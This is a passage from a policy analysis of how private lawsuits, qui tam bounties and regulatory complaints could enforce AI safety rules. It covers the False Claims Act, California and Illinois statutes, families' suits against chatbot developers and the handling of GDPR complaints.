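Competitors can sue too. Tushnet (2012), in *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs*, highlights Engstrom's finding that they often succeed but recover little money. They may use the suits as weapons in a wider business dispute and care less about how much they recover. An AI developer could likewise sue a rival that had won a government contract.

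### The constitutional challenge

In 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, became the first to rule the qui tam provisions unconstitutional. The case, *Zafirov*, was a relator's suit against a group of medical companies. Under Article II of the US Constitution, the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint officers of the United States. Mizelle held that a relator, who sues in the government's name, does an officer's work without such an appointment. She drew on doubts that three Supreme Court justices had expressed in an earlier case, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026).

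On 1 September 2026, three appeals judges unanimously overturned her decision. They held that relators are not officers, as several other appeals courts had done more than 20 years earlier, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). But they sent the case back to her to consider two other arguments. The defendants say that letting private people enforce federal law violates two constitutional provisions, one giving executive power to the president and the other making the president responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed.

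The government's power to take over or end a suit is a good answer to these arguments, and the dismissal of Jackson's suit shows that the power is real. But a relator can still start a case the president does not want. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that similar challenges were pending in two other appeals courts in September. The Supreme Court may eventually have to decide.

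A federal qui tam law for AI would face the same uncertainty under Article II. A state law enforced in state courts would largely avoid it, because Article II limits how Congress may assign federal power but doesn't govern how a state such as California assigns its own.

### AI companies as government suppliers

The False Claims Act already applies to AI companies that take federal money. An AI developer that lied to an agency about its safety tests to win a contract would be in much the same position as a contractor that overstates how well it protects government data. Such cybersecurity fraud is the closest parallel, and Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists cyber fraud among the department's priorities.

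In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical example, a company misdescribes the results of a dangerous test. An employee could sue under the Act if a federal agency bought the model because of that description, but not if only private customers bought it. The Act also does not cover a model that the company uses only for its own research.

The government could extend the Act's reach through its contracts. Relators often argue that a supplier who breaks a rule it promised to follow makes a false claim each time it then asks for payment. If federal contracts required AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks, an insider who knew of a breach might sue on this basis. Congress would not have to create a new right to sue, but the relator would still have to show that the breach mattered to the government's decision to pay.

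However, the government may not welcome such a suit. It opposed Jackson's partly because it supported the vaccine, and an agency that relies on an AI system might oppose a relator for a similar reason. The department has also been reluctant to join suits against the largest defence contractors.

These suits can also be slow. One that stays sealed for four years, as long as ChatGPT has existed, does nothing to stop a dangerous model during that time unless the government acts on the information. An insider who knows of an immediate danger would do better to alert a regulator with the power to intervene, and also sue if public money is involved.

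### California's experience with labour law

A wider qui tam law would have to set a penalty for the relator and the state to share, because when a developer skips a safety test and nobody is harmed, there is no loss to triple. *The New Qui Tam*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, proposes qui tam suits for breaches of state labour and consumer law. People who know of wrongdoing would sue for penalties on behalf of all the residents affected, and the state attorney general could take over the case.

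California has had a similar law since 2004. The Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue an employer for penalties that the state could have collected for breaches of labour law. They must first notify the state's labour agency, and can go to court if it does not take up the case within about two months. The usual penalty is $100 per affected employee for each pay period. An employer that underpaid 100 people every two weeks for a year would owe $260,000.

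The law became very popular with employees' lawyers, partly because many employment contracts ban class actions but could not waive a claim that belonged to the state. By the early 2020s, the agency was receiving several thousand notices a year, far more than it could investigate. Employers complained that small errors on payslips could lead to enormous claims. Business groups put a measure to replace the law on the November 2024 ballot, but withdrew it that summer when the legislature agreed to a reform.

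| | Before the 2024 reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue over a breach | An employee who suffered at least one of the employer's breaches | Usually only an employee who personally suffered that kind of breach |
| Employees' share of penalties | 25% | 35% |
| Employer that took reasonable steps to comply before the notice | No fixed cap | In most cases, at most 15% of the full penalty |
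| Employer that took such steps within 60 days after it | No fixed cap | In most cases, at most 30% |

In the example, the reform would raise the employees' share of the full penalty from $65,000 to $91,000. But if the employer had already taken reasonable steps to comply, the total penalty could not exceed $39,000.

The caps could work well for AI safety. A developer that regularly checked its own compliance and corrected mistakes would have less to fear from a suit over a late document. The new rule on who may sue would not work, because an engineer who sees a colleague falsify a test has usually not been personally harmed by the breach. A law for AI could instead require the person suing to have first-hand knowledge of the breach.

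The basis for counting penalties would also have to change. Labour law can multiply $100 by the number of underpaid employees because each has lost money. If an AI law multiplied $100 by the number of users, a missing safety report for a service with 100 million users would carry a $10 billion penalty. A fixed amount for each breach, or for each day it continued, would be easier to justify.

An employee who sues under the Californian law also shares the employees' part of the penalty with everyone affected. In the example, $91,000 divided among 100 people is $910 each, so the main financial incentive to sue comes from the lawyers' fees that the employer must pay if it loses. An AI insider who risks a career and valuable equity would need a personal reward like the one the False Claims Act provides.

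### Bounties and vague duties

Engstrom's 2014 study found that relators tended to exploit unclear rules, often in suits against a whole industry, and pushed the law in directions that public prosecutors would probably not have chosen. In 1997, for instance, the oil magnate Jack Grynberg filed about 60 suits accusing much of the oil and gas industry of underpaying the government. AI safety rules are also vague, so relators could decide which interpretations of them reach the courts first.

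The size of the penalty affects which suits relators bring. Suppose a suit costs a relator $300,000 and the relator's share is 25%. Suppose also that a suit over a clear duty, such as assigning every new model a risk tier, has a 90% chance of success, while a suit over a vague one, such as having adequate safeguards, has a 10% chance.

| Penalty (invented figures) | Expected reward, clear duty | Expected reward, vague duty | Suits worth bringing |
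|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $225,000 | $25,000 | Neither |
| $2 million | $450,000 | $50,000 | Clear duty only |
| $20 million | $4.5 million | $500,000 | Both |

In this example, a penalty of $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, would attract neither suit. A penalty of about $1.3 million to $12 million would attract only the suit over the clear duty. If the penalty were larger, relators would start to risk suits over vague duties, and some developers would pay to settle weak claims. But a penalty of $2 million would hardly deter a company with billions in revenue, so a legislature that wants larger penalties should limit the bounty to duties that a court can check from the company's records.

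Such duties include reporting incidents on time and telling the truth about test results. A bounty works especially well for the second duty, because an insider may have the original results and courts have long experience deciding whether a company knowingly made a false statement. A regulator with technical staff is better placed to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

A bounty for breaches of a developer's own safety framework would be riskier. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project depended on how to read an ambiguous sentence that the company had written. If every clear promise could lead to a suit, developers would have good reason to make fewer. A legislature would need to specify what a framework must contain before offering insiders money to enforce it.

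## Suits by injured people

Injured people sue in their own names and keep the compensation, whereas a relator sues on the government's behalf and may lose control of the case to it. Injured people don't need anyone's permission to sue. Regulators don't screen their claims first, and an attorney general can't have them dismissed. A court must rule on the claims unless the parties settle.

Some suits by injured people rely on a private right of action, for example in a privacy law. Others rely on general rules that judges developed about negligence and defective products. Families who have sued chatbot developers over a death have mostly used these general rules, so they did not need a law specific to AI.

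### What determines how many people sue

If a company unlawfully collected data from 10,000 people and cost each of them $20, none of them would hire a lawyer over that amount. Whether anyone sued would depend on rules that have little to do with how badly the company behaved.

A legislature can set a fixed sum for each violation, called statutory damages, so that victims do not have to prove what they lost. At $1,000 a person, the claims in this example total $10 million instead of $200,000. A class action lets one person sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so a single suit can collect the whole amount. Fee-shifting makes a losing company pay the other side's lawyers. This matters most in the United States, where each side normally pays its own.

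Companies can block many class actions through their terms of use. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and often bans class actions. The US Supreme Court allowed such bans in 2011. Lawyers responded by filing thousands of individual arbitration claims at once, because the company usually pays a fee for each. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate more than 5,000 workers' claims, and the fees came to about $9.5 million. OpenAI's terms contain an arbitration clause for American users. Such clauses generally do not bind people who never agreed to them, such as the victims of a shooting that a user planned with ChatGPT.

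Courts also differ in the injury they require. The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. In 2021 the Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses claim damages. The other 6,332 had errors in files that no outsider had seen, which the court did not consider a concrete injury. That ruling applies to federal courts, and state courts can require less.

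### Too many suits or too few

In the 1970s the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed letting private firms catch lawbreakers and keep the fines. In *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974), Landes and Posner argued that this would lead to too much enforcement.

The argument starts from the cost of catching offenders. If a violation does $1,000 of harm, a regulator could catch every offender and fine each one $1,000, or catch one in ten and fine that one $10,000. A company that breaks the law would pay $1,000 on average either way, but catching one in ten takes far fewer inspectors.

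A regulator can stick to this plan because it does not have to make a profit. A private enforcer, however, earns $10,000 from a $10,000 fine. In the paper's model, where anyone may compete to catch offenders, enforcers keep spending until the average cost of a conviction equals the fine. If they catch half of all offenders, a company expects to pay $5,000 for doing $1,000 of harm. Raising the fine makes the problem worse, because private enforcers would then catch a larger share of offenders, whereas a well-run regulator would catch fewer.

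This result compares private enforcers with an ideal regulator, but real regulators often have too little money. If a regulator catches only one offender in 200 and fines it $10,000, a company that causes $1,000 of harm expects to pay $50. If private suits raised the chance of getting caught to one in ten, the expected payment would rise to $1,000, the full amount of the harm. The model also assumes that private and public enforcers are equally good at catching offenders, but injured people may have evidence that a regulator lacks, such as a record of their own conversations with a chatbot.

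However, the basic model assumes that only guilty companies pay. An innocent company may settle a weak claim because a trial would cost more, which makes large bounties riskier than they are in the model. A legislature can reduce the incentive to sue by giving the person who sues only part of the penalty, as the False Claims Act does. Illinois instead gave victims the whole sum, which led to many suits.

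### Fingerprints and faces in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eyes, face or hands, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Before collecting this data, a company must explain why it is doing so and get written consent. If it does not, the people affected can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus lawyers' fees.

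Hardly anyone used Illinois's biometric privacy law until 2015, when users sued Facebook over software that recognised faces in their photos. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a mother sued an amusement park that had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass. She did not allege that anyone had misused the print, but in January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a violation of the law was enough to sue. After the ruling, lawyers began filing hundreds of class actions a year, mostly against employers whose staff clocked in with a fingerprint.

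| Company | What it allegedly did without proper consent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Recognised faces in users' photos | $650 million settlement, 2021 |
| BNSF Railway | Scanned truck drivers' fingerprints | $228 million verdict in 2022, later a $75 million settlement |
| Google | Grouped users' photos by face | $100 million settlement, 2022 |
| TikTok | Collected face data from videos | $92 million settlement, 2022, which also covered other privacy claims |
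| Clearview AI | Built a face recognition tool from photos it found online | Settlement for a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million, 2025 |

The BNSF case was the first to reach a jury. The jury found one violation for each of 45,600 drivers, and the judge awarded $5,000 per violation. He later threw out the total because the law did not require a jury to award the full amount. Clearview, an AI developer, could not afford a large cash payment, so the people whose faces it had used without consent accepted shares, which gave them a financial interest in its success.

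In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that a company breaks the law each time it scans the same person's finger. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it might owe its workers more than $17 billion. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*, the company had warned of "annihilative liability". It eventually settled for about $9.4 million.

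An ordinary employer could face a similar threat. In the next table, 200 workers each scan a finger at the start and end of every shift, 240 days a year for five years, which makes 2,400 scans per worker.

| How the court counts (invented employer) | Violations | At $1,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per scan | 480,000 | $480 million | $2.4 billion |
| Per person | 200 | $200,000 | $1 million |

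A worker is hardly worse off after the 2,400th scan than after the first, so liability per scan has little to do with harm and is a good example of the excessive reward that Landes and Posner warned about. In August 2024 the legislature limited damages to one award per person for each method of collection.

Federal trial judges had unanimously refused to apply the new limit to cases already in court, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), but a federal appeals court reversed them on 1 April 2026. The decision also supports companies' argument that judges may award less than the fixed sums, as Vedder Price's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026) points out. The ruling does not bind the Illinois Supreme Court, which has final authority over state law.

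The amendment helps employers much more than it helps AI developers. A developer whose chatbot unlawfully collected voiceprints from one million people in Illinois would still face claims of $1 billion, even at the lower rate.

Texas has had a similar law since 2009, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The first suit, against Meta over Facebook's face recognition, came in February 2022, nearly seven years after users in Illinois had sued. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion, which is more than twice the Illinois settlement but about the same per resident, roughly $50. The Texan approach was slower, but it spared small employers hundreds of suits over time clocks.

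### Why European claims are smaller

Article 82 of the GDPR also lets people sue for compensation, including for distress, but it sets no fixed sum. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about Austria's postal service, which had used an algorithm to predict people's political sympathies. One man was upset that it linked him to a party he disliked, and he claimed €1,000. The court ruled that a claimant must show damage as well as a breach of the GDPR, although the damage need not be serious. It has since added that the payment should compensate the victim, not punish the company.

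The amounts are therefore modest. In November 2024, in a case where outsiders had collected Facebook users' data in bulk, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data counts as damage. It suggested that about €100 might be appropriate, roughly a tenth of the minimum in Illinois. About six million people in Germany were affected, so the total could reach €600 million if they all claimed.

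Few injured people sue, because the loser in Europe usually pays both sides' costs, which can easily exceed €100. Many countries also restrict lawyers' success fees or require each victim to opt in to a collective action. Dutch law can instead include Dutch residents automatically unless they opt out. A complaint to a data protection authority costs nothing, which may partly explain why these authorities receive so many.

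### Families' suits against chatbot developers

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. According to Fortune (2025), they called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", particularly the chatbot's human-like manner and its tendency to agree with users. The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In 2024, a mother had brought a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output.

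OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Causation is likely to be a central dispute in many of these cases, because even a family that can show what a chatbot wrote cannot show what would have happened without it.

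Plaintiffs filed seven more suits on a single day in November 2025, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reported 30 new suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. By mid-October 2026 the total was around 80, including suits by states, according to an unofficial count in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026).

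There are more suits than separate failures, since the 30 Tumbler Ridge cases arose from one event. California has combined many of the suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Coordination spares judges from deciding the same legal question dozens of times, but each family still has to prove what happened in its own case.

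### Did the families prompt the states?

| Date | Private suits | Action by state attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A mother sues Character.AI | |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI on the 26th | 44 send a warning to AI companies on the 25th |
| September 2025 | | California and Delaware warn OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | |
| December 2025 | | 42 demand better safeguards and testing |
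| Early 2026 | | Kentucky sues Character.AI |
| June 2026 | | Florida sues OpenAI, and a group of states subpoenas it |
| September 2026 | 30 suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting | |
| October 2026 | Five more suits in two days | Eight states sue OpenAI |

It is not entirely clear that private suits prompted the states to act, although the overall order of events suggests it. The 44 attorneys general sent their letter a day before the Raine case, so they cannot have been responding to it. They singled out Meta, whose chatbots had reportedly flirted with children.

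The letter from the attorneys general of California and Delaware is better evidence. Ten days after the Raines sued, they told OpenAI that they had "serious concerns" and cited the death of "one young Californian", according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. But they had already spent months reviewing OpenAI's plans to restructure its business. They also cited a murder-suicide in Connecticut that had been in the news but had not yet led to a suit against the company.

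The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites three private suits as sources, including the Raines', and quotes at length from the conversations they had made public. The state might otherwise have needed a subpoena to get these records. The suits were only one prompt for Florida's investigation. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), it also looked into a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and later expanded to a homicide at another university.

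The eight states that sued in October had another reason to act, because in August Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that its platforms were addictive to children. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes the states' consumer protection suits against Meta as the template for the new ones. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling a dangerous product safe, so they do not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

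The families supplied evidence and probably made state action more likely, but nothing shows that the states acted only because of them. The families' influence is clearest in Florida, where the state's lawyers could build on work that private lawyers had already done.

### What has come out in court

A person who sues a developer can demand evidence from it, which a person who only complains to a regulator cannot do. In the stage called discovery, each side can demand documents from the other and question its staff under oath. A suit can therefore expose what a developer did before it released a model.

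So far, many of the best-known revelations in the chatbot suits have come from sources outside the suits. Families already had the conversations with the chatbots. The Raines later alleged that OpenAI had weakened its protections against suicide in February 2025, but they could find much of the evidence in rules that OpenAI had published for its models. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses Sam Altman of compressing months of safety tests for the model GPT-4o into one week. It quotes an employee's remark, which the *Washington Post* had published in 2024, that colleagues had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

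More internal material came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI over its move away from non-profit status went to trial. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had to read from his diary in court. In a 2017 entry, he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company and written that "making the money for us sounds great and all". Florida's complaint quotes the diary to argue that OpenAI put profit first. Evidence from a private suit thus helped a state bring its own case, although Musk's suit did not concern injured users.

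Discovery can also discourage people from suing. OpenAI asked the Raine family for a list of everyone who had attended Adam's memorial, along with photographs, videos and eulogies, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Dataconomy. The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment". A company may have a legitimate reason to ask about other causes of a death, but a family that expects such questions may decide not to sue.

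Settlements can keep evidence out of public view too. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several families' suits without disclosing the terms. Families are entitled to settle, even if regulators and other users would have learned more from a trial.

### California's companion chatbot law

California has since created a private right of action specifically for chatbot users. SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Bots that only provide customer service are exempt. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

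People who suffer an "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for a court order, lawyers' fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The Raines could not use this right because their son died before the law existed. The seven suits of November 2025 also predate it.

Unlike the Illinois law, SB 243 allows suits only over violations that injure someone. But like the Illinois law before it was amended, it sets damages "per violation" without saying how to count violations. If a chatbot failed to give each of 10,000 injured teenagers 100 break reminders, its operator could owe $1 billion if each missed reminder counted separately, or $10 million if violations were counted once per teenager. California could settle the question by copying the Illinois amendment instead of waiting for a court ruling like *Cothron*.

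The law may also give plaintiffs an easier case to prove. A court can much more easily check whether a reminder appeared or a company published its procedure than decide whether a chatbot's whole design was defective. The plaintiff must still show that the missing reminder caused an injury, which may be hard if the user would have ignored a reminder.

### Harm that has not happened yet

Private suits can address a developer's conduct before a model's release only after that conduct has hurt someone. The rushed tests of GPT-4o became evidence in the Carrier case because a family blamed the model for a death. If a developer rushes the tests of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody has used it for that, no one has an injury to sue over. SB 53 doesn't give private individuals a right to sue either.

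Attorneys general face fewer obstacles. Some of the October suits asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Iowa also included a separate claim about testing autonomous agents, as California did a month later when it sued over the Hugging Face attack. A judge may refuse such broad orders, but the states could ask for them without first finding an injured user.

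The threat of suits gives developers some reason to prevent a disaster, but less than the danger warrants. Landes and Posner assumed that a fine larger than an offender's wealth deters no more than a fine equal to it. The same applies to compensation. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $50 billion. A developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $6 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would spare the public $50 billion in expected harm.

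## What a regulator must do with a complaint

People who complain to a regulator about a developer may get anything from no reply to a decision they can challenge in court, depending on what the law requires the regulator to do. If they sue the developer instead, they can insist on a ruling.

| What the regulator owes | Example | What the complainant can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Complaints to the FTC | Nothing |
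| A reply | Complaints to the AI Office about AI systems | A reference number, and notice if the office is not responsible |
| Reasons | Complaints to the European Commission about competition | An explanation that a court can check |
| A decision by a deadline | Cross-border GDPR complaints from April 2027 | A decision, or a lawsuit if it does not come |
| A sanction for a proven breach | Most serious crimes in Germany | A court order to prosecute, if the complainant is the victim |

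Few regulators have a duty to sanction, because such a duty would make them spend time punishing trivial breaches. Even German law, which generally requires prosecutors to pursue offences, lets them drop minor cases.

### Court review of GDPR decisions

Two people complained to the data protection authority in the German state of Hesse about SCHUFA, a credit agency. Courts had released them from their remaining debts after insolvency. The public register deleted this information after six months, but SCHUFA kept it for three years, which could make it harder for them to borrow. The authority decided in 2021 that SCHUFA was acting lawfully. When they went to court, the authority argued that a complaint was only a kind of petition, so judges could check that it had handled the complaint and reported the outcome, but not whether the outcome was right.

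In *UF and AB v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected this argument and ruled that national courts must be able to examine every relevant question of fact and law. They can check whether the authority's choice of remedy was within its discretion, but they may not make that choice themselves. The CJEU also ruled that SCHUFA could not keep the information for longer than the public register did. The authority had therefore misjudged the law, and if its view of complaints had been right, no court could have corrected its decision.

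Full review does not entitle complainants to have a company fined. In another case from Hesse, a savings bank employee repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her and reported the breach to the authority, but did not tell the customer. He found out by chance, complained and argued that the authority had to fine the bank. The CJEU disagreed in September 2024, in a ruling reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024).

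An authority must use its powers when that is appropriate, necessary and proportionate to remedy a breach. It may take no corrective measure against a proven breach only in exceptional cases, for example if the company had suitable safeguards, ended the breach as soon as it knew and made sure it would not happen again. An AI developer that fixed a data leak within hours might qualify for this exception, but one that kept using unlawfully collected data could not.

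### People who complain often

An Austrian man, F R, sent his country's data protection authority 77 similar complaints about different companies in about 20 months, or almost four a month, and often telephoned with further requests. According to noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025), the authority had set a limit of two complaints a month. It refused to act on one of his complaints, calling it excessive.

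The GDPR allows authorities to refuse excessive complaints or charge a fee for them. But the CJEU's *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025) established that an authority cannot treat complaints as excessive because of their number alone. It must prove an abusive intention, such as a plan to paralyse it with complaints about companies that have nothing to do with the complainant. The court noted that a person may file many complaints simply because many companies have ignored their requests.

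The court also ruled that an authority cannot refuse a frequent complainant because the complaints take staff away from other people's cases. Member states must give authorities enough resources to process all the complaints they receive. This settles the legal argument about staffing, but a complainant cannot make a parliament raise the authority's budget. The ruling gives authorities little protection against complaints written with AI. If 10,000 people each used a chatbot to file one complaint, the authority would have to prove that each person had an abusive intention to refuse them all.

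Austria's Supreme Administrative Court soon interpreted abuse broadly. According to the law firm Schönherr's *Austria* (2025), it held that an abusive intention does not require malice and can include complaining for publicity or out of hostility. A lower court also treated complaints as abusive if they would place an unreasonable extra burden on the authority. That is hard to reconcile with what the CJEU had said about resources.

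Schönherr goes further and argues that wanting to change a widespread practice or strengthen data protection in general is an improper motive for a complaint. That would threaten test cases like noyb's, which often have these aims. The CJEU's reasoning weighs against this view, because the court valued complaints partly for alerting authorities to breaches.

### New rules for cross-border complaints

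Complaints about large AI developers usually involve several EU countries, because the same service processes data in all of them. On 26 November 2025, the EU adopted a regulation on how authorities handle such cases, as Pingen reports in *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*, and it applies from 2 April 2027. Complaints filed before then, including noyb's two about false statements by ChatGPT, remain under the old procedure.

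The European Parliament and Council's regulation *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) makes complaining fairly easy. Complainants must give their name and contact details, help to identify the company and describe the alleged breach. An organisation must also prove its legal status and, if it acts for someone, its mandate. Authorities may not demand further information before they accept a complaint, although national rules on matters such as language and signatures still apply. Authorities may limit the length of submissions, which should help them handle long texts written by chatbots.

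A complaint must concern the complainant's own data. A report of a breach that affects only other people is a tip, and the regulation gives the person who sent it no right to a decision.

#### Early resolution

Authorities can use "early resolution" to quickly close complaints about individual rights, such as the right to see or erase one's data. If the authority has evidence that the company has ended the breach, it tells the complainant that the complaint no longer has a purpose. If the complainant does not object within four weeks, the authority can treat the complaint as resolved.

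Resolving a complaint early, once the company complies, suits someone who only wants a copy of their data. But if one customer in 100 complains, a company could ignore every request until someone complains, then satisfy only that person. noyb accuses the Austrian authority of already dropping cases when companies comply at the last minute. The regulation lets the lead authority investigate the same practice after an early resolution, but does not require it to.

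#### Deadlines

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The authority that receives the complaint rejects it if information is missing | 2 weeks |
| It passes a valid complaint to the lead authority | 6 weeks |
| The lead authority confirms that it is responsible | 6 weeks |
| It submits a draft decision to the other authorities | 15 months, or 12 in a simple case |
| It extends the 15-month limit in an exceptionally complex case | Up to 12 more months, once |

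A complex case could take about 30 months to reach a draft decision, and the deadline covers only the draft. In noyb's complaint about Facebook's advertising, the Irish authority took more than 40 months to reach a draft, and a dispute between authorities delayed the final decision by another 14 months.

An authority that misses a deadline can still issue a valid decision. But if the complainant sues it for failing to handle the complaint, the court must take the missed deadline into account. The digital rights network EDRi welcomes the deadlines and the duty to decide every case, but its *A missed opportunity for enforcement* argues that lead authorities, usually Ireland's, keep too much discretion and that complainants get few safeguards.

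#### What complainants gain

Every complaint must lead to a decision that the complainant can challenge in court. Before rejecting a complaint, authorities must explain why and give the complainant three to six weeks to respond. If the lead authority intends to find a breach, the complainant can comment on a version of its preliminary findings with trade secrets removed.

Complainants may deal only with the authority where they filed. That authority issues any rejection, so someone who filed in Austria can challenge it in an Austrian court even if the case was led from Ireland. This may matter as much as the deadlines to someone without a large legal budget.

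### Priorities in EU competition law

Competition law gives the European Commission more freedom to choose its cases. The leading judgment, *Automec II* from 1992, concerned an Italian car dealer whose contract BMW had refused to renew. The dealer complained that BMW's distribution system broke the competition rules. The Commission declined to investigate, partly because an Italian court was already hearing the dispute.

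The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the refusal. It ruled that the Commission may prioritize cases by how much the alleged breach matters to the common market, how likely the Commission is to prove it, and how much work an investigation would take. But the Commission must study each complaint carefully enough to judge these factors, and explain any rejection well enough for a court to check it for errors of fact or law. Under later rules, complainants can also comment before the Commission rejects their complaint, and the Commission aims to tell them within four months whether it intends to pursue the case.

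A regulator with few staff could be allowed to decline a complaint as long as it explains why the case is not a priority. This is a good compromise because the regulator still has to read the complaint, but explaining the decision takes much less work than investigating. A complaint with strong evidence can still be turned down because another case is more urgent.

*Automec II* could also help companies that complain about AI models. The court said that the Commission can be required to rule on whether a company broke the law only if the Commission alone can decide the matter. Only the Commission can decide whether a company broke the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so a downstream provider could argue that it is entitled to a ruling as well as a chance to comment. This argument is untested, and the Commission could reply that the AI Act doesn't give complainants a right to a ruling.

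### American agencies' freedom not to act

In the US, the Supreme Court ruled in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In the early 1980s, prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for executions, and sued when it refused.

The court reasoned that an agency has to weigh the chance of success, its resources and its other priorities, and knows more about these than a judge does. It also compared agencies to prosecutors, who may decide not to bring charges. But the *Automec II* court also accepted that regulators must set priorities, and it still required an explanation that judges could check, so scarce resources are a better argument for light judicial review than for no review.

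Congress can override the presumption by passing a law that specifies when an agency must act. The Supreme Court also left open whether judges could step in if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it abandoned its legal duties. If the FTC announced that it would never enforce consumer law against AI developers, a complainant might rely on this possible exception. A decision to drop one investigation of OpenAI would almost certainly not qualify.

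### Petitions about dangerous cars

Congress created a stronger right for people worried about defective vehicles. Anyone can send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a complaint about a single incident. They can also file a defect petition, a formal request for an investigation, usually with evidence of a problem in many vehicles. The agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons for any denial.

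NHTSA has often missed this deadline. An Associated Press review, published by Claims Journal (2014), examined all 15 petitions that drivers had filed since 2010. NHTSA was late in 12 cases, and in eight it took more than a year to open an investigation or close the case. The review does not include the number of petitions NHTSA granted. Granting a petition opens an investigation but does not guarantee a recall.

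NHTSA replied that most petitions did not contain enough data and that it often needed more than 120 days. It had only about 50 defect investigators for 238 million cars and trucks. But it received only about three petitions a year (15 in more than four years), so the number of petitions cannot explain the delays. The agency faced no penalty for missing a deadline, although it could fine carmakers that did.

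One of these delays concerned Jeeps that could catch fire in rear-end crashes. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, filed a petition in November 2009, and NHTSA took more than nine months to grant it and open an investigation. By the time Chrysler agreed to a recall in June 2013, three and a half years after the petition, the investigation had found 51 deaths in fires. Chrysler maintained that the Jeeps were as safe as similar vehicles.

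NHTSA was still often late years later. The Transportation Department's inspector general audited 27 NHTSA investigations from 2018 and 2019, and 26 had missed the agency's own deadlines, according to autoevolution. The sample included defect petitions and other kinds of investigation. A separate audit by the same office found that 87.5% of petitions to change safety standards filed between March 2016 and December 2020 did not get an answer from NHTSA within 120 days.

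A petition can force an agency to address a pattern it has overlooked. NHTSA had received thousands of complaints about General Motors cars with faulty ignition switches, which investigators later linked to at least 13 deaths. It opened no defect investigation before GM began recalling the cars in 2014. Nobody had filed a petition, so the agency never had to explain publicly why it was not investigating.

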